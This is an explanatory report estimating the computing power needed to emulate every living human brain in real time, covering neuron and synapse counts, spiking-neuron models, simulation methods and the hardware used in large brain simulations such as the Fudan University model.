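# Total compute needed to emulate every living human in real time

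## Emulation, FLOP/s and the number of people

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's inner workings as well as the resulting behaviour. No one has yet built one of a human brain, but researchers have estimated how much computing power it would take. Multiplying the power needed for one brain by the number of living people gives the power needed to emulate everyone at once, at the speed at which people actually think. Demographers know the number of people to within about 25%, even allowing for growth later this century. Published estimates of the computing power for one brain differ by about 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), mainly because researchers assume very different amounts of biological detail.

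### What an emulation reproduces

The brain does most of its fast signalling through cells called neurons. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs down a long fibre to other neurons. The fibre meets those neurons at synapses, small junctions where an arriving spike usually releases a chemical that pushes the next cell's voltage up or down. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, so a model of a particular person's brain needs that person's synapses, not just typical ones.

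*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where one machine can emulate another by reproducing its low-level functions in software. The paper uses "simulation" for a model that only has to match the outward results, and "emulation" for one that also has to match the internal causes at some chosen level of description.

Simulation and emulation can be defined more strictly in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at step t. A rule f takes the inputs I and the present state to the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its update rule is also the same as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. The compute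 needed per brain is then the compute needed to run that update rule repeatedly. A program that reached the same outputs by a shortcut might need far less compute, but it would be a simulation.

Read literally, this definition is too strict for any brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains are noisy and still work. If a model's errors were smaller than the brain's own noise, its behavior would be, for practical purposes, indistinguishable from something the original could have done. Precision beyond the noise level would therefore add to the compute without improving the emulation.

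*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, because the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, also sets a minimum for calling a model an emulation, though a model can meet it and still be a poor likeness of the brain. The model must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synaptic connections and a variety of cell types, and it must run on the timescale of spikes. Its neurons must be at least point neurons, which are model cells with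 no spatial extent, described by one or a few variables.

### FLOP/s and real time

Computers usually store fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, a kind of scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A job's size is measured in FLOP and a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s takes a thousand seconds to finish a job of 10^18 FLOP.

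Real time means that one second of simulated brain activity takes one second on the clock. Sandberg and Bostrom would accept an emulation that ran faster or slower than its original, so real time is an extra condition. An emulation running at a tenth of normal speed needs a tenth of the FLOP/s, although the number of operations per simulated second stays the same.

FLOP/s is a useful common unit, but it measures only arithmetic. A machine also has to hold the model in memory and move signals between its chips. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that these two tasks now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing does. A computer with enough FLOP/s can therefore still run slower than real time.

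### Counting neurons and synapses

The human brain has 86 billion neurons, by the usual estimate. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the head and takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. Fewer than a billion are elsewhere.

The widely used figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71 (Goriely 2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*). Their mean was 86.1 billion and their standard deviation 8.1 billion, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true mean of 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found a mean of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Age, sex, brain weight or an unnoticed difference in procedure might account for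 the gap, but Goriely finds no clear explanation in the data. The disagreement matters little here because the extremes of the two intervals, 61 and 99 billion, differ by a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. Rounding 86 billion up to 10^11, as many estimates do, adds less than 0.1 orders of magnitude.

Synapses are harder to count. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total between 10^14 and 10^15, and their web edition lists the human count as still to be determined. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published figures that range from 1,000 synapses per neuron, in a standard textbook, to nearly 30,000, in a study of a small block of cortex. The number varies between people and between layers of the cortex, and changes with learning, but some of the spread comes from double counting. Every synapse joins two neurons, so counting both the inputs and the outputs of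 each neuron and multiplying by the number of neurons counts each synapse twice. Nowinski halves the product for this reason. The textbook's total of 10^14 follows from 1,000 synapses per neuron only if the product is not halved.

The most reliable count is for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex and has 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%. That region alone exceeds the textbook total for the whole brain, so 10^14 is too low if taken literally. With 16 billion neurons, the neocortex averages about 10,000 synapses per neuron. The whole-brain total is probably in the low hundreds of trillions, because most neurons in the cerebellum are very small granule cells with only a handful of inputs each. If the cerebellum's neurons had as many synapses as cortical neurons, the total would be nearly 9 × 10^14. Published compute estimates use both ends of the range, and this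 choice alone can change a result by an order of magnitude.

### The formula

With these counts in hand, the general calculation is:

**World total = people × elements per brain × operations per element per step × steps per second**

The last three factors multiplied together give the compute needed per brain. An "element" is whatever the model tracks, such as a neuron, a synapse, part of a neuron or a molecule. A model with several kinds of element needs a separate product for each kind, and the largest usually accounts for most of the total.

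Suppose, with round numbers chosen only for the arithmetic, that a model tracks 10^11 neurons, performs 10 operations on each at every step, and takes 1,000 steps per second. One brain then requires 10^11 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^15 FLOP/s, and 8.3 billion people require 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. If the model instead updates 10^15 synapses at the same rate, with 10 operations on each, one brain requires 10^19 FLOP/s. The world total is then 8.3 × 10^28 FLOP/s, ten thousand times more for the same population.

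Both versions are clock-driven, so the computer updates every element at every step, even if nothing has happened to it. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, so the number of updates depends on the spike rate instead of the number of steps. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second for neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus (a region important for memory). These rates come largely from clinical patients, and some cortical neurons may average 10 to 20 spikes per second or more during a task. At one spike per second per neuron, 10^15 synapses receive a total of 10^15 spikes per second. If each spike takes 10 operations to process, emulating one brain requires 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^19.

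The formula covers only brains, so the totals exclude simulated bodies and surroundings, as well as the computing needed to scan a brain and turn the images into a model. Sandberg and Bostrom treat a simulated body and surroundings as separate requirements, because an emulated brain without sensory input or muscles to control could hardly behave like the original. They assume that only some parts of the body would need modelling. The totals also assume that every person, including infants, has the same adult brain.

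### The number of people

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still presented as its current edition in 2026, puts the world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN's demographers see an 80% chance of a peak this century. For 2026, the medium scenario gives 8,300,677,000 people, according to *All countries* from the French demographic institute INED.

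The last six digits mean very little. *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics* (Engelman, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of the world's countries have held a census since the start of the covid-19 pandemic. India last completed one in 2011 and Nigeria in 2006–2007. Even so, a 10% error in the count for India, which has a little under a fifth of the world's people, would shift the world figure by less than 2%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) provides a partial check, since the bureau compiles its own database. It gives a world population of 8.2 billion in July 2026, about 1% below the UN figure.

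Forecasts of the peak differ more. The Census Bureau expects 10.6 billion in 2092. At the low end, an August 2026 paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author projects a peak of 9.0 billion as early as 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). The disagreement is about how far birth rates will fall, and it has little effect on the compute total. Going from 8 to 10 billion people multiplies the total by 1.25, which is about a tenth of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 1.25 ≈ 0.097). The gap between the lowest and highest of these peaks is smaller than that.

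The rest of this report uses a world population of 8.3 billion, so the world total is the compute needed per brain multiplied by 8.3 × 10^9. If emulating one brain takes 10^20 FLOP/s, emulating everyone takes 8.3 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

### Eleven levels of detail

The remaining step is to choose the elements. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala brought to the Oxford workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds something smaller.

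1. **Computational module:** high-level information processing, as in classic AI
2. **Brain region connectivity:** one functional module per brain area, with the wiring common to the species
3. **Analog network population model:** the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons
4. **Spiking neural network:** individual spikes and the changing state of synapses
5. **Electrophysiology:** ion channels (pores in the membrane that let charged atoms through), currents and voltages
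6. **Metabolome:** concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism
7. **Proteome:** concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes
8. **States of protein complexes:** how proteins fit together
9. **Distribution of complexes:** where these assemblies sit inside the cell
10. **Stochastic behaviour of single molecules:** the positions of individual molecules
11. **Quantum:** quantum interactions in and between molecules

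Each level down the list has smaller and more numerous elements. Each level also has its own characteristic timescale, which limits the length of the model's time step. The number of elements and the number of steps per second can therefore increase together.

An emulation can leave out the finest physical detail only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details of the small scale. One can predict how light builds up in a laser without following each atom, but predicting a turbulent fluid requires tracking the small swirls as well as the large ones, because there is no such gap between scales. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one usable cut-off between atoms and whole regions, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if it had none.

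Nobody has settled the empirical question of where the cut-off lies. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9, even if mature ones could later run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the least detailed level that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, and that a full account of what its cells compute probably needs level 6 or deeper.

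## Networks of simple spiking neurons: 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP/s per person

The coarsest models that still track every neuron are networks of point neurons, level 4 on the eleven-level scale. Simulating a human-sized network takes about 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Most of that spread comes from the synapses, because a brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons and the amount of computation depends heavily on how often a program updates them. The choice of neuron model explains a smaller part.

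### Two model neurons

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a single variable, the voltage V. Incoming current pushes V up, and a leak in the membrane pulls it back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. With voltages measured from rest, the equation that Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, give is:

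**τ dV/dt = RI − V; if V ≥ threshold, then V ← 0**

I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and the time constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. A computer replaces the continuous equation with small steps of length dt:

**V ← V + (dt/τ) × (RI − V)**

If the program computes dt/τ beforehand, each step takes two multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and a comparison with the threshold. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, also counts four operations and one comparison for a 1 ms step. This is the source of the usual figure of five operations per simulated millisecond.

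The model is cheap because it does very little. Izhikevich lists 20 prominent features of real neurons' firing, such as bursts, delayed spikes and spikes that follow the end of an inhibitory input. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron reproduces three of them, and he calls it "one of the worst models to use in simulations" unless the aim is to prove mathematical results. His own model, from 2003, adds a second variable u for the slower currents that pull the voltage back after a spike:

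**dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I**
**du/dt = a(bv − u)**
**if v ≥ 30 mV, then v ← c and u ← u + d**

The parameter a sets the speed of recovery, b the sensitivity of recovery to the voltage, c the voltage after a spike, and d the jump in u. A modeller can obtain all 20 features by changing these four numbers, though no single cell shows them all at once. Izhikevich counts 13 operations per simulated millisecond. Writing out a 1 ms step term by term gives the same total, with eight operations for v, four for u and one comparison.

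Simulating 10^11 neurons takes 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s at five operations per neuron per millisecond, and 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at thirteen. For every living human, the totals are 4.2 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Using 10 operations instead gives the familiar figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

These counts hold only for coarse time steps, and later tests suggest that the second is too low for accurate solutions. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, compared models at the time steps each one needed for an accurate solution. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron still needed the least computation, but Izhikevich's model needed about as much as the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Izhikevich had put at 1,200 operations per millisecond. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues measured processor time instead of counting operations and also found that the two models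 needed similar amounts. They attribute the problem to the way the program resets v and u after a spike. A spike usually occurs between two time steps, so both resets are slightly wrong, and the errors build up from spike to spike.

However, their test cells fired 70 to 120 times a second, far above the average in a resting brain. A cell that fires once a second would build up such errors much more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 10 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond for a coarse run of Izhikevich's model and hundreds or thousands for an accurate one. At 1,000 operations per millisecond, the neurons alone would need 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, or 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP/s for everyone.

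### Ten thousand synapses per neuron

So far the current I has come from nowhere. In a network it comes from synapses, and in a simple model each synapse i has a conductance g_i, which measures how strongly it is acting on the cell at that moment. An arriving spike raises g_i by the synapse's weight w_i, and the effect then dies away:

**τ_s dg_i/dt = −g_i; when a spike arrives, g_i ← g_i + w_i**

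A program that followed this recipe literally would have to step 10^15 such equations forward, at the cost of 10^19 FLOP/s worked out earlier.

It rarely needs to. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review that first appeared in 2007, describe a standard shortcut. If all of a neuron's synapses decay at the same rate, their equations add up to one equation of the same form for the total g:

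**τ_s dg/dt = −g; when a spike arrives at synapse i, g ← g + w_i**

One total per neuron replaces 10,000 synapse variables, and the result is mathematically identical. The program still has to store every weight, but it uses each one only when a spike arrives at that synapse, to perform one addition. A neuron with several kinds of synapse needs one total for each kind.

The shortcut works only if synapses are linear, meaning that each spike adds the same amount regardless of the synapse's earlier activity. Saturating synapses are not linear, because a second spike soon after the first adds less. Neither are synapses that use NMDA receptors, which are common in the cortex and important for learning. The shortcut also works for some models in which synapses change strength with experience. The figure of 10^19 FLOP/s therefore describes a network in which the program recalculates each synapse's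 separate state a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived.

### The spiking row in the 2008 table

Many later discussions take their figure for spiking networks from the table of processing demands in Sandberg and Bostrom. The row for level 4 lists 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections, 10 operations per entity and 1,000 steps per second. It gives the result as 10^18 FLOP/s, but the product is 10^19 if the entities are connections and 10^15 if they are neurons.

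A single operation per connection, or 10^14 connections, would give 10^18, but the row lists neither. The paper's companion table on memory gives each connection four state variables, which one operation could not update. According to the paper, the main load scales with the number of synapses. Its inputs therefore point to 10^19. However, the human brain probably has only a few hundred trillion synapses, which would give a few times 10^18, roughly midway between the two figures.

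The discrepancy mattered little for the original purpose of predicting when computers would become powerful enough. Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing power per dollar to grow tenfold about every four to six years, and they judged exact numbers unnecessary. Multiplied by the world's population, the two figures give 8.3 × 10^27 and 8.3 × 10^28 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, an online summary of such estimates, repeats the lower figure of 10^18 for this level.

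A second confusion concerns the 10^15 in the same table, which is the estimate for level 3. That model has 10^8 populations of about a thousand neurons each, joined by 10^13 connections. Each connection takes one operation 100 times a second, which gives 10^15 operations per second. The model contains no individual neurons or spikes, and each step lasts 10 ms, about ten times as long as a spike. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the 2008 range as starting at 10^15, but that figure comes from a model that would fail their own minimum for an emulation.

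By coincidence, updating 10^11 point neurons without their synapses also takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the compute needed to match what a brain can do is about 10^15 FLOP/s as well, but it does not describe an emulation.

### Clock-driven and event-driven programs

At each time step, a clock-driven program advances every neuron by dt, checks which neurons have crossed the threshold, and adds the connection weights to their targets. An event-driven program keeps a queue of upcoming events sorted by time. It takes the earliest event, updates the receiving neuron's state to that time, adds the weight, and checks whether the neuron fires. If it does, the program queues new events for all the neuron's targets.

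Sandberg and Bostrom take their cost formulas for the two methods from Brette and colleagues. For N neurons that fire F times a second on average and have p synapses each, the costs per simulated second are:

**Clock-driven: c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p**
**Event-driven: (c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p**

c_U is the cost of updating one neuron and c_P the cost of delivering a spike to one synapse. c_S is the cost of calculating when a neuron will next fire, and c_Q that of putting an event in the queue and taking it out again. The clock-driven formula already assumes the merged synapses described above, so its synapses do nothing between spikes.

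This estimate assumes 10^11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each, one spike per neuron per second, and time steps of 0.1 ms. Each second, the clock-driven program performs 10^11 ÷ 10^-4 = 10^15 neuron updates and delivers 10^11 × 10^4 = 10^15 spikes. At 10 operations per update and one per delivery, it needs 10^16 + 10^15 = 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The event-driven program makes the same number of deliveries but must update the receiving neuron at each one. These updates alone take 10^16 FLOP/s, not counting the operations needed to manage the queue or predict spikes.

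The event-driven program's saving disappears even though each neuron fires only once a second. With 10,000 inputs, a neuron receives a spike every 0.1 ms on average, so the event-driven program updates it as often as the clock-driven one does. The two methods make equal numbers of updates when firing rate × inputs per neuron × time step = 1. At four spikes per second, the upper end of the typical resting range, the event-driven program needs 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s and the clock-driven one only 1.4 × 10^16. With 1 ms steps and one spike per second, the clock-driven program needs 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a fifth of what the event-driven one needs.

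Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless expect event-driven methods to save a few orders of magnitude. They compare these methods with a different kind of clock-driven program, which updates every synapse at every step, typically every 0.1 ms. At 10 operations per synapse, this would take 10^15 × 10 × 10^4 = 10^20 FLOP/s, ten times more than with 1 ms steps. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive cuts the number of synaptic updates by a factor of 1/(F × dt), which is 10,000 at one spike per second and 1,000 at ten. Most of the savings therefore come from skipping idle synapses, which a program can do while still updating its neurons at every step.

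The FLOP/s figure also omits the memory and work that event-driven programs need to queue spikes. Spikes take time to travel, so the queue has to hold every spike on its way to a synapse. With 10^15 deliveries a second and an average delay of 1 ms, about 10^12 events would be waiting at any moment. In a binary heap, a simple sorted structure, the work per event grows with the logarithm of the queue's length, and log₂ 10^12 is about 40. Better structures keep the work per event constant on average, but Brette and colleagues note that the constant is large. Splitting the queue across many machines would shorten each part.

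Exact event-driven methods also require a formula that calculates a neuron's state at each event directly from its state at the previous one. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has such a formula because its voltage decays exponentially between inputs. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations do not, and suitable algorithms for Izhikevich's model did not yet exist when the review appeared.

### How short the steps must be

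The event-driven method gives exact spike times. Brette and colleagues fed the same input to a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in an event-driven run and in clock-driven runs with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms. Under strong input, small differences in voltage could add up until spikes came late, vanished or appeared where the event-driven run had none. In a network of 225 neurons, bursts of synchronous firing shifted, vanished or appeared depending on the method, but average firing rates hardly changed.

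The differences grew when the team added spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule that strengthens a synapse if its input arrives just before the neuron fires and weakens it if the input arrives just after. In a test with 1,000 such synapses on one neuron, the same synapse could grow stronger at one precision and weaker at another.

Small random timing errors may not matter, because the brain is itself noisy, but rounding spike times to a clock tick introduces a systematic error. Inputs from just before and just after a spike can land on the same tick, and the learning rule then strengthens both. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably needs a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms to capture spike timing, so the 1 ms step in their table is borderline. Shortening the step to 0.01 ms would raise the compute for neuron updates in the worked example from 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

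### World totals

The table below assumes 8.3 billion people and 10 operations per update. Every row except the population model and the published 10^18 figure assumes 10^11 neurons. Every row that counts synapse updates or spike deliveries assumes 10^15 synapses.

| Model | Calculation for one brain | FLOP/s per brain | World total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations, level 3 | 10^13 × 1 × 100 | 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
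| Point neurons without synapses, 1 ms steps | 10^11 × 10 × 1,000 | 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Clock-driven neurons with merged synapses, 0.1 ms steps, 1 spike per second | 10^16 + 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| Event-driven, 1 spike per second, queue excluded | 10^15 × 10 | 10^16 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| Level 4 as published in 2008 | factors do not match | 10^18 | 8.3 × 10^27 |
| Every synapse updated, 1 ms steps | 10^15 × 10 × 1,000 | 10^19 | 8.3 × 10^28 |

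The neuron-only row is a lower limit on the arithmetic, not a working brain model, because it leaves out the delivery of spikes between neurons. Delivering them at a rate of one spike per second adds 10^15 FLOP/s, so a complete network with 1 ms steps needs at least about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP/s for everyone. With a more realistic synapse count, the synaptic terms would be several times lower.

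### What point neurons leave out

All of a point neuron's synapses feed a single voltage, so it doesn't matter where on the cell an input arrives. Real neurons receive most of their input on dendrites, branching fibres where neighbouring inputs can combine nonlinearly, so that parts of one cell act like small networks. Sandberg and Bostrom think this may affect what the brain computes in ways that no point model can capture.

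These models also have no explicit ion channels. The parameters a, b, c and d in Izhikevich's model reproduce a firing pattern but don't correspond to measurable properties of the membrane, so the equations can't directly represent a drug that blocks one type of channel. The simplest networks also omit glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that can shift a whole circuit from one pattern of activity to another.

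Networks of simple spiking neurons need not include learning. The scenario from Zanichelli and colleagues that needs the least compute combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose effect rises and fades smoothly after each spike but whose long-term strength is fixed. Such an emulation could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a mind without any synaptic change would be severely confused.

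Adding plasticity need not take much compute if the rule acts only when spikes occur. Even 100 operations per synaptic event would require 10^17 FLOP/s per brain at one spike per second. But Sandberg and Bostrom consider it very likely that a single weight per synapse is too simple, and that a realistic synapse needs a handful of changing variables. If a program cannot solve exactly for how those variables interact between spikes, it has to update them at every time step, and the requirement rises back towards 10^19 FLOP/s.

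## What human-scale simulations have needed in practice

The figures for spiking networks are theoretical counts of arithmetic operations. Several groups have also run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, which gives an independent check. None of the simulations with a published speed ran anywhere near real time. Scaling the recent large ones up to real time and a realistic number of synapses implies a peak hardware speed of roughly 3 × 10^19 to 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s per brain, even though they use some of the simplest neuron models available. That is thousands of times more than the arithmetic alone needs, mainly because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

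### From slowdown to real-time hardware

A simulation that takes 65 seconds to produce one second of brain activity has a slowdown of 65. If doubling the hardware doubled the speed, the amount needed for real time would be:

**Real-time hardware = hardware used × slowdown**

The result can be expressed as a number of processors or in peak FLOP/s, the rate a machine would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. Multiplying it by 8.3 billion gives the hardware needed to emulate everyone.

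The doubling assumption is optimistic. Chips in a large machine have to exchange spikes, and a model with 1 ms steps must finish each round of computing and messaging within 1 ms to run in real time. Adding chips divides the computing among them but does not make messages travel faster. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, tested this on a Chinese supercomputer. With four times as many nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), their whole-brain network reached 94% of the ideal speedup. A network half that size reached only 71% on the largest configuration, because there was too little computing left to overlap with the communication. The conversions below multiply the hardware by 15 to several million. They show how much hardware would match the workload, but a machine that large might still be too slow.

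### Fifty days for one second

Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the two-variable neuron model described earlier, finished a simulation of a network the size of a human brain on 27 October 2005. By his account in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the network had 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. A cluster of 27 processors, each running at 3 GHz, took 50 days to simulate one second.

The network resembled a human brain mainly in size. It represented a 30 cm by 30 cm sheet of cortex and parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, but not the cerebellum, which contains most human neurons. According to a project description on Acamedia, the run was a benchmark of the resources needed and used a simplified version of an existing model, with the same anatomy but no plasticity.

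The program regenerated the connections as needed instead of storing them. TCU 360, a student news site that covered one of his lectures, reported that the run processed more than 10,000 terabytes of data, which is about 10 bytes per synapse and far more than 27 computers of the time could hold in memory.

Fifty days is 4.32 million seconds, so running in real time would take 27 × 4.32 million, or about 117 million, of the same processors. Izhikevich gave their clock speed but not their FLOP/s. Assuming a peak of two operations per clock cycle, typical of Intel chips of that period, each could do 6 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The implied hardware for one brain is then:

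**27 × 6 × 10^9 × 4.32 × 10^6 = 7.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s**

For every living human, the total is 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP/s. The assumed speed could easily be too low by a factor of two. A grant abstract on Grantome describes a similar cluster with two 3 GHz processors in each node, and if Izhikevich's 27 "processors" were 27 such nodes, both totals double.

The program must have updated most synapses only when a spike arrived, as the lower compute estimates for spiking networks assume. Updating every synapse at every 1 ms step would have taken about 10^19 operations, and the cluster could have performed at most about a tenth of that in 50 days, even with two processors per node.

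### The Fudan University model

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes a model with 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built the network from brain scans of one of its own members and ran it on 14,012 GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel.

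The speed depended on how often the neurons fired. One simulated second took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time, which Schons also uses in *Building Brains on a Computer*, therefore applies to the highest of these firing rates. Going from 7 to 30 spikes per second multiplied the number of spikes by 4.3 but the running time by only 1.8. A straight line through those two results suggests that a simulated second would still take about 49 seconds if no neuron fired. Much of the time evidently went on tasks that recur at every step, such as updating neurons and coordinating chips.

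Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, a more technical account of the same system, put the cluster's theoretical peak at 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 9 × 10^12 per GPU. They do not name the chip but compiled the program with ROCm, AMD's software for GPUs. At 7 spikes per second, real time would take 14,012 × 65, or about 911,000, of these GPUs, with a combined peak of 8.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 30 spikes per second, it would take 1.66 million GPUs and 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The world totals at these two rates are 6.8 × 10^28 and 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

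The arithmetic was far smaller. With 10 operations per neuron update, one per spike delivery and 1 ms steps, the formula for clock-driven programs gives:

**10 × 86 × 10^9 × 1,000 + 47.8 × 10^12 × 7 = 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s**

The real-time hardware has almost 7,000 times that capacity. Ten operations is probably too few for these neurons, which receive four kinds of synaptic input, but even 40 would leave a gap of about 2,000 times.

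### Why the chips do so little arithmetic

Most of the gap comes from moving data. Each Fudan GPU can fetch 10^12 bytes a second from its memory and perform 9 × 10^12 operations a second, so it must perform nine operations per byte fetched to reach its peak speed. Delivering a spike means fetching a synaptic weight and adding it to the receiving neuron's total. If a weight is four bytes, the GPU can fetch enough weights for 2.5 × 10^11 additions a second, less than 3% of its peak. Even that rate assumes a steady stream of data, but the neurons that receive a spike are scattered across memory and machines.

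Lu and colleagues found that, at 7 spikes per second, the steps that summed incoming spikes ran at 2 to 3 billion FLOP/s per GPU, about 0.03% of peak. The fastest part of the calculation reached 150 billion FLOP/s per GPU, or 1.7% of peak. They describe the simulation as limited by communication and memory access rather than by computation.

Messages between nodes are inefficient for a similar reason. In the network that Feng and colleagues ran, the average message was 357 bytes, while network links typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Sending these messages one at a time would use about 4% of the available bandwidth, so the program bundles them and sends some early, taking advantage of the delays spikes have in a real brain.

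The paper estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for simple networks count useful operations, so these measurements don't refute them. Someone buying general-purpose computers would have to budget for peak FLOP/s, which is thousands of times higher.

### Too few synapses, and none of them a particular person's

The Fudan model has an average of 556 synapses per neuron, compared with several thousand in a real brain, and its stated wiring suggests even fewer. Lu and colleagues gave each cortical neuron an average of 1,000 inputs and each cerebellar neuron 100. Multiplying those averages by the number of neurons in each region gives 23.9 trillion connections, almost exactly half the published total of 47.8 trillion. Lu and colleagues might have counted two receptor types at each connection separately, or counted every connection from both ends. In either case, each connection would have needed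 twice as much hardware as the published total implies.

If hardware scales in proportion to synapses, reaching 10^14 synapses from the published total would require 2.1 times as much hardware, and reaching 10^15 would require 21 times as much. At 7 spikes per second, that gives 1.7 × 10^19 and 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s per brain. These estimates may be too low, because communication took longer when Lu and colleagues gave a smaller network more synapses and proportionally more GPUs.

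The scans did not show individual synapses. The group divided the brain into cubes 3 mm across and assigned neurons to each in proportion to its grey matter. A cube of cortex received about 834,000 neurons on average. A form of MRI that traces the brain's fibre bundles supplied the probability of a connection between any two cubes. This type of MRI cannot show which way signals travel. The program then drew the individual connections at random.

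To tune the model, the group adjusted synaptic strengths until the simulated blood-oxygen signals matched the person's functional MRI scans. The average correlation at rest was 0.93. During a task in which the person rated pictures, it was 0.98 in the visual area that the group had fitted to the scans, but only 0.53 across the brain. The group tuned a smaller network of 200 million neurons and drew the full model's synaptic strengths from the same statistical distributions. Two networks with entirely different synapses could pass this test about equally well, so passing it is little evidence that a model contains anyone's memories.

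Lu and colleagues list further omissions, including learning, the time spikes take to travel and many kinds of ion channel. Their 1 ms steps also produced voltage errors of around 5%, relative to steps a thousand times shorter, within one simulated second. According to Schons, the longest run covered about five minutes of brain activity.

### Jülich's plans for JUPITER

Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and their Italian partners want to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (at least 10^18 FLOP/s). The target of 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses is an extrapolation by Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*.

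The largest network the team simulated had 230 million neurons, about 1% of the target, and 2.59 trillion synapses, about 3%. It ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, where the operator's rules prevented larger runs. To see whether bigger networks would fit, the team had four processes each build their share of an imaginary larger network, without simulating any activity. This tested construction time and memory, but not how fast the full network would run.

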